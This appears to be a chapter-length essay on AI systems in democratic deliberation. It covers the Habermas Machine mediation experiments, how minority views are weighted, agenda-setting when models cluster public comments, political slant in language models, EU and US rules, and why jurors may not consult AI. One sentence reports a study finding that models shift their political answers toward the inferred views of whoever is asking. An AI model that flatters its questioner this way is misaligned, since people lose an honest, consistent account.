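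The experiments reported in the 2024 article involved 5,734 people in the UK. One compared the system with human mediators. According to Huxley's *Habermas's Machine*, this comparison had 439 participants, and each group had three questions about government policy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statement. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

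The preference was real but modest, since the figure would have been 50% if people had liked both kinds of statement equally. The researchers also picked the human mediators at random, one from each group of six, rather than using professionals, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*. A trained facilitator who had listened to the group for a weekend might do better. The AI's speed is harder to match, since it took seconds and people took several minutes.

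Members' opinions also moved closer together after they used the system. Pearce's article on the study, *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes its finding that this did not happen when people exchanged views directly, without a mediator. This suggests that the mediated process brought opinions together, but it doesn't show which part of the process did so. People who used the system read several polished summaries of the group's position and criticized one of them, and a human mediator could have members do the same.

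The convergence contrasts with DeliberationBench, where people's opinions did not move closer together after they chatted with a model alone. One explanation is that a chatbot responds to one person's views, while a group statement contains other people's. Members who read "We believe" also learn where the group apparently stands, and some may adjust their opinions to fit in even though nobody is watching them.

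The researchers then repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the UK population demographically, and the main findings held. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* gives the assembly's size as 200 people. On certain topics, separate groups also shifted in the same direction. A government would see this pattern if a shared model were influencing all the groups, or if the same good arguments had persuaded people in each of them.

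To check for undue influence, the researchers tested whether a statement's bias towards one side predicted how members' opinions changed. They found no statistical relationship, which is reassuring about differences between statements. But if all the statements on a topic leaned the same way by about the same amount, the test could miss their influence because their bias would vary so little.

### How much weight minorities received

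A summary of five opinions can leave out the one that differs from the rest. To check whether the system's statements did this, the researchers used text embeddings, which represent similar texts as similar lists of numbers. They calculated which mixture of the members' opinions came closest to the winning statement, and used each member's share of the mixture as that member's weight. They assigned members to the majority or minority based on whether they had initially agreed or disagreed with the proposal.

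In a group with four supporters and one opponent, a proportional statement would give the opponent a weight of about 20%. The statements the system wrote from the opinions alone were roughly proportional. After the critiques, minorities tended to get more than their share, probably because people who disagree with the first statement have more to say against it, so the critiques contain more of their material.

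A minority can receive a high weight without getting what it wanted. For example, the statement "Cyclists are right to fear busy roads, but we believe the main roads should be widened first" resembles the cyclists' opinions but gives them nothing. Tessler and colleagues themselves call the measure imperfect, because common ground may take a form that appears in no member's original opinion. Chooi and colleagues add that the result is an average over many groups, so it doesn't guarantee anything to the minority in any one group.

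It is also debatable whether a view's weight should depend on how many people hold it. *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, a response by Spang and Coeckelbergh on the *Science* website, argues that stakes should count too. If the only wheelchair user in a group of five can't cross the street at a high kerb, one fifth of the statement may be too little for their view. Tessler and colleagues' reply to the general worry about weighting by numbers is that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minorities. That would help people who are outnumbered, but it wouldn't identify those who have the most to lose.

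### Does the system look more neutral than it is?

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. As MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes it, participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how much its output depends on design choices, such as the ranking method. Pearce quotes their warning that changes to the model's parameters "would shift which statements are selected as most representative". In the cyclists' case, for example, the same five opinions produced Roads under one rule and Junctions under another. A member who knew that the result depended on the rule might read "We believe" more sceptically.

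Tessler and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer. A voting rule is explicit, so outsiders can inspect, debate and replace it, unlike a human mediator's judgment. Tessler and colleagues also recommend explaining the system to participants and showing them their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. This answer works well for the voting rule but is less convincing for the two language models, because nobody can inspect their workings in the same way. The paper acknowledges that this opacity could undermine the legitimacy of the result.

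Researchers could measure how much perceived objectivity matters by showing people identical statements labeled either "AI" or "human mediator". In the Olympic forecasting experiment, such labels made no clear difference, but people may treat political statements differently from betting odds.

Not everyone sees AI as neutral. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They judged descriptions of possible uses, not actual AI output. Still, an assembly that announces an AI mediator in its invitations might lose some of the people who would have questioned the mediator most.

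### The idea of deliberation built into the system

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects to the AI mediator's design. Members work alone and contribute only four times, twice by writing and twice by ranking, and they can't defend an argument or answer someone else's. The system takes their preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be. The process must also end in an agreed statement, so the group can't conclude that its positions are irreconcilable.

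He adds that this misreads Habermas. On his account, Habermas thinks people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but does not expect or require them to reach it. Any result, and the procedure that produced it, should stay open to challenge.

Critics are right that participants in the experiments did the four tasks in isolation, but the algorithm doesn't require this. For example, members could talk between steps 5 and 6 and write their critiques afterwards. The criticism that preferences stay fixed fits the results less well, since many participants changed their minds. However, they did so without anyone having to give them reasons in person, and that part of the criticism still stands.

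Tessler and colleagues respond to the criticism about the demand for agreement by saying that "common ground" is flexible. A statement could record that the group agrees on safer junctions and disagrees on wider roads, which would give the next meeting an agenda. They also describe the output as a proposal that members can reject. But the 2024 system mostly produced statements of shared belief, and its developers trained its reward model on which statements people ranked highest. It is unclear whether a frank account of a disagreement would often rank highest.

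A related weakness of rankings is that some draft always comes first, even if all five members dislike every draft. The experiments partly avoided this problem by also having participants rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. An organizer who published only the winning text would hide those ratings.

### Members who never meet

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy of technology, argues that deliberation is a social process. People learn to respect their opponents by dealing with them, and much of that learning comes from the friction that the Habermas Machine avoids. He criticizes the 2024 study for measuring agreement and approval but not trust, empathy or mutual respect. The system may have found a compromise in wording without resolving the underlying conflict.

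Tessler and colleagues accept that members who never interact may not develop trust and empathy, and that a policy can later fail without them. They also see benefits in keeping members apart, because no one can dominate the conversation and members may be more honest if nobody judges them. In surveys after the sessions, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt pressured to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. These results answer part of Sætra's question about understanding, but they don't show how participants felt about each other.

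The 2026 paper also cites deliberations on Stanford's online platform, where participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one. This is a different arrangement, in which software manages the conversation but people still talk to each other. The ratings therefore give an assembly little reason to replace its round-table discussions, though they do suggest that members can have a good discussion without a human moderator.

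The lack of contact between participants matters more when they may need to trust each other, as with residents who will live next to the same new road for twenty years. It matters less in a consultation of 100,000 people who could never all meet. The realistic alternative there is a survey, and an AI mediator requires more of participants than a survey does.

### From five members to a thousand

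The experiments tested groups of up to five, which a human can still mediate. Tessler and colleagues see the main promise in much larger groups, but they also expect problems there. A system that maximizes approval among a thousand people might write something short and bland, and nobody could easily check its statement against a thousand opinions.

One proposal is to work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But layers can distort the result. If each level followed a majority of six out of ten, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 well-placed residents could outvote the other 784. Seating people at random makes that arrangement extremely unlikely, but a view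 held by 20% of the people at every table could still disappear in the first round.

Other limits would matter even in a group of five. The system relies on people describing their opinions sincerely, and members who want to influence a real budget might learn to exaggerate. It also doesn't check whether the opinions rest on facts. If three drivers wrongly believe that a bus lane costs ten times its actual price, the statement may reflect their mistake. The system's developers deliberately set this problem aside and suggest that an AI adviser could supply balanced information beforehand.

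Some newer projects give the AI a different role in the group. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that a faster mediator still leaves participants with all the reading and writing, so it lets AI representatives deliberate for them. Members then lose most of what they would learn by taking part, and the process adds another prediction about what each person would say.

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI should look for common ground. Sixteen students in the Netherlands discussed two climate policies in groups of four. In one session, the AI summarized the discussion and suggested compromises. In the other, it introduced arguments from people whose views were missing, based on a national survey of more than 12,000 people. Fewer students moved further in their group's original direction when the AI introduced missing views than when it suggested compromises.

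With only four groups, this is a pilot at best. There were also no sessions without AI, so the compromise-seeking version may not have pushed anyone toward more extreme views. Discussion among people who already lean the same way often has that effect, and the AI may only have failed to prevent it. The pilot does point to a gap in the Habermas Machine's design. A system that works only from participants' opinions can't detect whose views are missing, such as those of people who take the bus.

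### What a mediator frames and a note-taker does not

A human note-taker also frames a discussion by choosing words and leaving things out, but their task is to record what people said. A mediator like the Habermas Machine writes new statements in the group's name and chooses among them by how much it predicts members will approve, which affects which of the members' points are kept.

The wheelchair user's point about kerb height matters a great deal to that member and hardly at all to the other four. If those four slightly prefer a shorter statement, every draft that mentions kerbs may lose to one that doesn't. A note-taker has no such reason to leave the point out. The wheelchair user can bring it back in a critique, but only after noticing that it is gone, and a new draft that includes it must then win another election.

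The first winning statement also frames the critiques and the revision that follow. Members write their critiques in response to it, much as people with an autocomplete assistant responded to its suggestions. Someone who reads that the city should rebuild dangerous junctions will probably comment on which junctions, or on the cost. A member who cares most about buses may not think to ask why the statement is about junctions. The system then writes the revision from both the statement and the critiques, so the topic tends to stay the same even if the position changes.

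Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could use the system to produce drafts and edit them before the group sees them. This would help if the facilitator had heard the discussion and compared the draft with it. But participants in Röttger and colleagues' study rarely edited the AI's paragraphs, even though these were about their own opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* calls for participants to be able to trace how a system has represented their contributions and contest the result, rather than only approve it. With a human note-taker, members can do this by asking who said what.

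### Found or manufactured agreement

A group has found agreement if its members share a position, or come to share it for reasons they accept, and the statement expresses that position. Agreement is manufactured if members approve mainly because of the wording. A driver might approve of Junctions because it sounds like smoother traffic, and a cyclist because it sounds like slower cars. Flechtner's comparison of human and AI groups relied on a similar distinction. It used the Deliberative Reason Index, which can detect people who want the same policy for unrelated reasons, as a high approval rating can't.

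One suspicion is that AI mediators win approval by being vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on statements from the Habermas Machine experiments. One of the paper's authors, Michiel Bakker, also helped to build the Habermas Machine. They measured how much people would disagree about what a statement means in practice. For each concrete case, raters judge whether the statement permits it, and the disagreement is:

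disagreement = 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the raters' average judgment, from 0 (the statement forbids it) to 1 (the statement permits it). Suppose all five members approve of Junctions and then have to say whether it permits the city to remove 20 parking spaces next to a dangerous crossing. If the two cyclists say yes and the three drivers say no, *p* is 0.4 and the disagreement is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The statement's ambiguity score is the average disagreement over many cases.

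Dong and colleagues looked at eight topics with about 70 statements each, using only groups that had started with at least one supporter and one opponent. More ambiguous statements did not win over more people, and they seem to have weakened support. A smaller share of members strongly agreed with them, larger shares slightly agreed or were neutral, and the share who disagreed hardly changed.

This is evidence against the suspicion, but it has two weaknesses. The raters were language models, and in the one domain where the researchers compared the models' scores with people's, the two matched only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect). The analysis also compares the system's statements only with each other, so it would not detect whether all of them were vaguer than what a good facilitator would write.

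An assembly could run the same test by asking its members to apply the statement to a few awkward cases before the final vote. If they disagree about the parking spaces, they can discuss it while there is still time to change the text.

Researchers could also swap statements between groups. Each group would rate its own statement and one that the system wrote for another group on the same question, without knowing which was which. If members approved of both equally, their own statement's appeal would not come from how well it captured their particular views. Groups with similar opinions should get similar statements, so the test would be most informative for groups whose opinions differed widely at the start.

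A tougher version would take groups with the same mix of opinions and randomly give each group either a case for Roads or an equally well-written case for Junctions, both in the form "We believe". If each text won high approval in every group that received it, the approval would be weak evidence of what the members wanted. If drivers and cyclists consistently accepted Junctions and divided over Roads, that would be good evidence that the system had found something they shared.

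As a last check, organizers could ask members several weeks later for their position and their reasons, without showing them the statement again. Assemblies that reconvene anyway, as the French convention did, could begin by asking each member to write down what they thought they had agreed to.

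## Who sets the agenda when AI sorts the options

When the three drivers and two cyclists used an AI mediator, Roads won if the mediator drafted it and Junctions won if the mediator left Roads out, although nobody interfered with the vote. Whoever decides which options reach a vote, and in what order, can influence the result without changing any member's mind. Political theorists worked out how this happens long before anyone used AI to sort options.

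### When the order of votes picks the winner

Suppose 99 members have to choose one priority for the traffic budget. They form three blocs of 33, and one bloc, the cyclists, ranks buses last because they dislike sharing lanes with them.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Roads | Buses | Cycling |
| Bus passengers | Buses | Cycling | Roads |
| Cyclists | Cycling | Roads | Buses |

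Roads beat buses by 66 to 33, buses beat cycling by 66 to 33, and cycling beats roads by 66 to 33. The majorities go round in a circle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the assembly votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair comes first.

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| Roads beat buses | Cycling beats roads | Cycling |
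| Buses beat cycling | Roads beat buses | Roads |
| Cycling beats roads | Buses beat cycling | Buses |

The option left out of the first vote always wins the second. An organizer who knew the members' rankings could therefore pick the winner by choosing the order. Software with no data on those rankings would also decide the winner when it ordered the options. If it listed them alphabetically, members would vote between buses and cycling first, and the money would go to roads.

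Members can resist the effect of the order if they know how the other blocs will vote. In the first row, the drivers could vote for buses instead of roads. Buses would then win both votes, and the drivers would get their second choice instead of their last. The order matters only when majority preferences form a circle. If one option would beat each of the others, it wins in any order, provided it is on the list.

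### When members can only say yes or no

The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal modeled a different kind of control in 1978, in which one party writes a proposal and voters can only accept it or keep things as they are.

Suppose a city now spends €2 million on cycling. Each assembly member has a preferred amount and votes for whichever option is closer to it. The median member prefers €5 million, with half the others wanting less and half wanting more. The city's cycling office writes the proposal, and it wants €9 million.

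The median member is €3 million away from the current budget, so they will accept any amount less than €3 million away from 5. The office can therefore propose €7.9 million. The median member votes yes, and so does everyone who wants more than they do, which makes a majority. The limit is:

highest amount that can pass = 2 × median member's preference − current amount

The limit here is 2 × 5 − 2 = 8, so the proposal has to stay just below €8 million. The proposer can ask for more the less the median member likes the current situation. If cycling currently got nothing, the limit would be €10 million and the office could get its full €9 million. If cycling got €4 million, the limit would be €6 million.

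The proposer has this power only if members cannot amend the proposal. If someone could propose €5 million as an alternative, it would beat €7.9 million. The proposer also has to know roughly what the median member wants, and a cautious proposer would ask for less than the limit.

An AI system could create the same choice unintentionally. Suppose several residents ask for €4 million to €6 million for cycling, and a cycling club sends a detailed plan for €7.5 million. The system groups all these proposals under "more money for cycling" and uses the club's plan as the example because it is the most complete. If the members then have to choose between that plan and the current budget, the plan wins.

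### From 400 suggestions to six options

A tool often groups similar suggestions from residents into clusters by comparing their text embeddings. Someone has to choose the number of clusters or their minimum size. Suppose 12 of the 400 suggestions ask for a congestion charge and 30 ask for higher parking fees. The charge might get its own cluster if there were twenty, but it would probably share one with parking fees if there were six. It could not have its own if each cluster needed at least 15 suggestions.

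A minimum cluster size can leave out a lot of material. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) used clustering to find political issues in about 32,100 requests that people had sent to chatbots. With the minimum set at 15, only 61% of the requests ended up in a cluster. That was acceptable for finding common issues, but residents whose suggestions were left out would have reason to complain. *In your own words* (2026), a study of free-text survey answers, found that one clustering tool assigned no theme to between 17% and 30% of them. Another tool, in one of its settings, produced different themes when the answers were shuffled.

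The tool, or a language model attached to it, then names the clusters and turns them into options. "Charging drivers" and "paying for better buses" could describe the same 42 suggestions, but members would probably react differently to each name.

AI can also rank members' questions for experts. If there is time for only ten of sixty questions, the ranking determines what evidence members hear. A tool that ranked questions by how many members had asked something similar would put the wheelchair user's question about kerbs near the bottom.

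After the hearings, a summary of the testimony determines what material members have when they draft. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summaries of 3,000 opinions about ten social questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the result.

An organizer who receives too few submissions might ask a model what the public would say. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones. About 60% of the claims in the AI comments concerned procedure, and fewer than 1% drew on personal experience. In the human comments, 16% of the claims concerned procedure. A traffic agenda built this way might focus on the consultation process and leave out problems that residents know from experience, such as the crossing outside the school.

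### Four models and the same 1,260 comments

The clearest documented case of models producing different themes comes from *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US federal proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. Using five differently worded prompts, they had each model classify whether a comment supported the rule and label its main argument in a word or two. In a separate test, they gave the models a list of 17 categories that human experts had drawn up.

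| Model | Average number of themes | Support or opposition correct | Theme correct with the experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 237 | 93% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 232 | 93% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 162 | 94% | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 137 | 96% | 41% |

GPT-5.4 found 100 more themes than Mistral, and its own count ranged from 196 to 288 depending on the wording of the prompt. All four models put a comment under the same theme only 1.4% of the time, even after the researchers merged labels with similar meanings. For 78% of comments, the models produced three or four different themes. They were almost equally good at telling supporters from opponents, so an agency that tested only this would have thought them interchangeable.

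One comment came from a convenience store worker who feared that fresh food would spoil on the shelves. GPT-5.4 labelled it "small store burden", Gemini "inventory waste", and the other two "small business impact". None of these labels is wrong, but a policymaker who reads about burdens on small stores may think of exempting them, while one who reads about waste may think of changing the stocking rules for perishable food.

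All four models agreed on 30% of comments when they used the experts' list. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid the disagreement instead of resolving it, because a model that must pick one of 17 categories can't show that a comment fits none of them well. An organizer might still prefer the list because people can read and argue about it before the sorting starts.

Some of the variation would disappear in an assembly, where organizers would have to reduce 137 or 237 themes to a handful of options. Whoever merged the themes would decide which differences remained. The study also covers just one set of comments on a fairly technical rule. It supports one half of the claim about agenda-setting power, which is that different models turn the same public input into different lists. It can't show whether an assembly's recommendations would have followed those lists, because nobody voted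 on them.

### How much human reviewers correct

British government departments already use such tools for public consultations, with officials checking the themes. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the department's tool has analysed 200,000 responses. Without human help, it found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had found in the same material. In an earlier study that the department cites, this share ranged from 46% to 80% across 20 models.

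Two teams of human analysts would also produce different lists, so the missing quarter is not simply the tool's error. In live consultations, where officials reviewed the AI's themes and could add their own, the tool had found 90% of the themes on the final list. That figure may be inflated, because the officials saw the AI's themes before settling on the final list and could have anchored on them, overlooking themes the tool had missed.

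Najera and colleagues showed a human reader AI models' labels for 40 comments. The reader then changed 21 of their own labels, and 12 of the new ones matched a theme that a model had suggested. The other nine were themes that no model had suggested, so seeing the AI's labels also gave the reader new ideas.

Consult, another British tool, lets the policy team add, edit or remove themes before AI sorts the responses into them. For *Consult Evaluation* (2025), the government's Incubator for AI had 125 people check 87,738 sorted responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Individual reviewers left Consult's sorting unchanged 73% of the time, while pairs of reviewers agreed exactly in 65% of cases. The Incubator concluded that reviewers agreed with the tool's sorting more often than with each other's.

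The test's design makes that result likely, because all the reviewers started from Consult's answer. If two people each independently leave 73% of the answers unchanged, they will both leave the same answer unchanged only about 53% of the time, and they will agree on the rest only when they make the same correction. A fairer test would have people sort the responses without seeing the tool's answer.

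The test also mostly measured how well Consult sorted responses into an agreed list, not whether the list was good. The best evidence of the list's quality is that reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.5% of responses. This suggests the list had no large gaps, but it could still omit a proposal made by 3% of residents.

### Commissioner, organizer and developer

These choices belong to different parties, and members can see some of them much more easily than others.

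| | What it can change | Who can see the change | How it could happen without intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | The assembly's question, the budget, the choice of supplier | Everyone can read the question; fewer people see the contract | A question about "reducing congestion" leaves out pedestrian safety |
| Organizer | The system prompt, the number of themes, the source documents, the order of votes | Its own staff, and members if it publishes the settings | A default of six themes hides the congestion charge |
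| Developer | The training data, post-training, rules on what to refuse, updates | Its own staff; others can only compare the model's answers | An update meant to shorten answers also drops rare views from summaries |

One organization can hold more than one of these roles, and an organizer's tool usually depends on a developer. *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that the transport department's tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. The department designed the process with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, but did not train the underlying models.

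Organizers can usually override a model's default position. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's election in September 2026. When told that a proposal was a good idea, the models argued for it between 83% and 93% of the time, and when told that it was a bad idea, they argued against it at least 97% of the time. But in IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues found that models were harder to steer on issues where they had a strong default.

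An organizer therefore has more direct control over one assembly than the developer does. The developer's choices matter most where the organizer gives no instruction, and they affect every assembly that uses the model. Developers can also change a model without changing its name. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the dates of their tests because they did not assume a model would behave the same way later.

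### A political slant that many models share

If all models leaned the same way, an organizer could not escape the slant by switching developers. IssueBench tested eight models available in November 2024, including versions of Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, by requesting essays, blog posts and other texts on 212 issues. Every model had a usual position (for, against or neutral) on more than 70% of the issues, and these positions were very similar across models. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the two least similar models differed by an average of 0.02.

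The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues for which the researchers had data on American voters. The voter data came from volunteers on a website, and 20 issues may not represent politics as a whole. The models from one country also shared some positions that the other models did not. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was more favourable than the other models to China's political system.

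The Swedish results from 2026 are more varied. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar positions, but most of ChatGPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, and Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged 1.22 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (for), while the other five averaged −0.03.

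All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the parties' positions could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that was always neutral would therefore come out closest to the party with the mildest positions.

The political lean researchers find also depends on how they test for it. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test of eight models, seven leaned left and Grok showed no significant lean on average. But *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models which looked left-wing on a Swiss political questionnaire were closest to centrist parties when they voted on real Swiss referendums. Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or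 conservative. An adviser that votes this way could favour the current traffic budget over every alternative and still pass a test for left-right balance.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican. Part of the measured slant may therefore come from models fitting their answers to the researcher's apparent views. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models all leaned the same way on 8 of 24 issues, and that changing the language of the prompt shifted their positions more than any other method tested.

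The evidence supports a widespread but uneven left-of-centre slant in models' default answers, with exceptions that have become easier to find. It reveals much less about how models sort options. Najera and colleagues' four models distinguished support from opposition about equally well but organized the comments differently. By contrast, the six models in DeliberationBench moved people's opinions by similar amounts. An organizer who wants to know how a model will sort 400 suggestions has to test it on sorting.

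Choosing a neutral model does not fully solve the problem either. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that the middle between left and right is itself a political position, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Even stating a fact can favour one side. In their example, a model avoids recommending a school budget by saying that schools currently get 30%, which some people may hear as an endorsement of that figure.

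They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, since it can be a matter of degree. A model can, for example, present every reasonable view or disclose its slant. Each method has a drawback. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide what counts as reasonable, and the model's answer may become too long to be useful. For the traffic budget, it is therefore fair to ask an organizer to explain a list of options, but not to produce one that favours nobody.

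### The business interests behind the tools

A more fundamental criticism is that the whole market for deliberation tools has an agenda. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) describe two European Citizens' Panels they observed in 2023, in which the European Commission consulted randomly selected EU residents. At the panel on virtual worlds, a virtual-reality artist told participants that people could be truly equal in such worlds, and the organizers gave them headsets for an online session. The headsets added little and made it harder for older and less technically confident people to take part. The panel's final recommendations called for close cooperation with private companies.

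In the panel on studying and training abroad, organizers used an image generator to create pictures of the people the policy was meant to help. Several showed women of colour. Participants could discuss what such women might need, but few such women were on the panel to set the topics.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández see a shared commercial interest behind this. Consultancies sell assemblies to governments and adopt AI because it makes their work easier, while technology companies gain a new market and a democratic image. Both have a reason to describe the problems of assemblies as technical ones that a product can solve, such as cost, speed and size. Questions about who owns the technology, or whether trade unions and social movements should have more power, then get less attention.

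They also object to how the Habermas Machine's developers chose topics. A language model generated "potentially divisive" questions from a few examples. They argue that such a system will tend to pick disputes people already recognize and miss things everyone takes for granted but perhaps shouldn't. In the traffic-budget assembly, it might generate a question about whether to widen the roads but not about whether the city should own so much parking.

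The account of these interests is plausible, but the panels are weak evidence that the interests changed the outcome. There was no comparison panel without headsets or a virtual-reality artist, and a panel of randomly chosen citizens might favour cooperation with business anyway. The headsets were not AI. Human facilitators summarized and categorized what people said, and the organizers combined the groups' proposals into the list for the final vote. The panels are better evidence that organizers could already shape the options before they had AI to help.

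### Was the power there already, and can anyone inspect it?

Defenders of AI tools can reply that commissioners and organizers have always set the agenda, as when the French climate convention's committee built its groups around energy demand. They can add that software is easier to inspect than a committee.

The first reply is right about where the power comes from, and AI can reduce one kind of omission. Human analysts sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, while the transport department's tool processes every one. But a shared tool can affect hundreds of decisions, while a committee's choices affect one assembly. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, and its notice *Consult* (2026) announces a full rollout of that tool across departments in 2027. The developer is also a new party, and members can't question the people who trained a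 model the way they could interrupt the French economists.

The second reply is partly right. Anyone can read Consult's code, because the Incubator has published it. A tool can also process the same suggestions again with a different model, prompt or number of themes, as Najera and colleagues did 20 times, whereas a committee can't forget its first list and start again. But reading the code doesn't reveal why a language model put the congestion charge under "other revenue". Inspection mainly involves comparing outputs, which requires the original suggestions, access to several models and someone with the time to do it.

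Organizers could also make more of the process explicit. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a method that selects a short list of statements by a stated rule, with a mathematical guarantee that the list represents the range of opinions proportionally. The paper tests the method on suggestions for improving a city. A language model still has to write the statements and estimate how much people would agree with them. The guarantee allows for some error in both tasks, but weakens as the errors grow.

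Members can do some of the checking themselves. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that has supported a citizens' assembly in Luxembourg. The tool transcribes small-group conversations and identifies themes while people are still in the room, so they can dispute its interpretation. Members would find it harder to spot a theme that the tool had missed at another table than to object to a bad label.

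### What EU and US rules cover

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

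A system prompt instructing an adviser to deceive members about the cost of bus lanes might meet the first conditions, but a city would still have to ask whether a different traffic budget is a significant harm. A default of six themes would almost certainly fall outside the ban because it involves no manipulative technique. The Act also classifies AI systems meant to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, which brings extra duties. That category probably doesn't cover an assembly's internal vote, which is neither an election nor a referendum.

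In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies in December 2025.

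Fisher and colleagues' reasoning implies that an order singling out one ideology is not itself neutral. In practice, the order may work more like a disclosure rule, because suppliers can show compliance by revealing the system prompt, test results or other documentation. Those disclosures would help an agency see what an organizer had told the model to do, but they would be less useful for finding unintended slants.

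The order covers purchases by federal agencies, so it would not apply to a city that bought an adviser for its own assembly. It could apply to an agency that used AI to sort public comments like those on the food-stocking rule. But no known partisan instruction caused the four models to produce different themes. An agency could buy any one of them and read its system prompt without learning which themes the other three would have listed.

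## Why jurors may not consult AI, and what would follow if they could

Jurors are not allowed to ask an AI system about a trial, although a city can buy an AI adviser for its citizens' assembly and encourage members to use it. A juror who breaks this rule may force the court to restart the trial and, in some countries, risks prison. The reasons for the rule would apply even to an AI system that never made a mistake.

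### Evidence that both sides can challenge

In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear and explains the law. Jurors must base their verdict only on that evidence and the law as the judge explains it. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury* is a model instruction for federal judges in the western United States. Judges who use it tell jurors not to search the internet, consult dictionaries or visit places mentioned at the trial. They warn that such research could expose jurors to "inaccurate, incomplete or misleading information that has not been tested by the trial process".

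In court, witnesses take an oath, and the other side can cross-examine them, call its own expert or ask the judge to exclude the evidence. Suppose a juror in a burglary trial asks a chatbot how reliable fingerprints are. The answer may be correct in general, but the defence doesn't know the juror has read it, so it can't point out, as it could with an expert witness, that the print in this case was smudged.

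Judges also keep some true information from jurors because it could lead them to convict for the wrong reason. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Hudson, Froehle and Thomas, 2026), a request for the US Supreme Court to hear a recent case, describes an early example. In Mattox v. United States (1892), a bailiff told jurors that the defendant had killed before, and the jury also heard a newspaper article about the strength of the evidence. The Court reversed the murder conviction without considering whether the other evidence would have been enough to convict. A chatbot that searched the web for a defendant's name could give a juror the same kind of information.

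The Ninth Circuit's instruction, last revised in March 2025, lists seven social media platforms, including X and TikTok, but does not mention AI. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020), which offer wording to federal judges across the country, predate ChatGPT by more than two years.

The Ninth Circuit's wording still bars jurors from using AI, because it forbids any research. But a juror who asks a chatbot to explain a legal term or help with a note to the judge may not think of this as research. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026), an article for defence lawyers, therefore recommends asking judges to ban generative AI by name. It gives the example of a juror who asks a chatbot for the legal standard for negligence. The answer may sound authoritative but come from another state's law, and the juror would have no way to tell.

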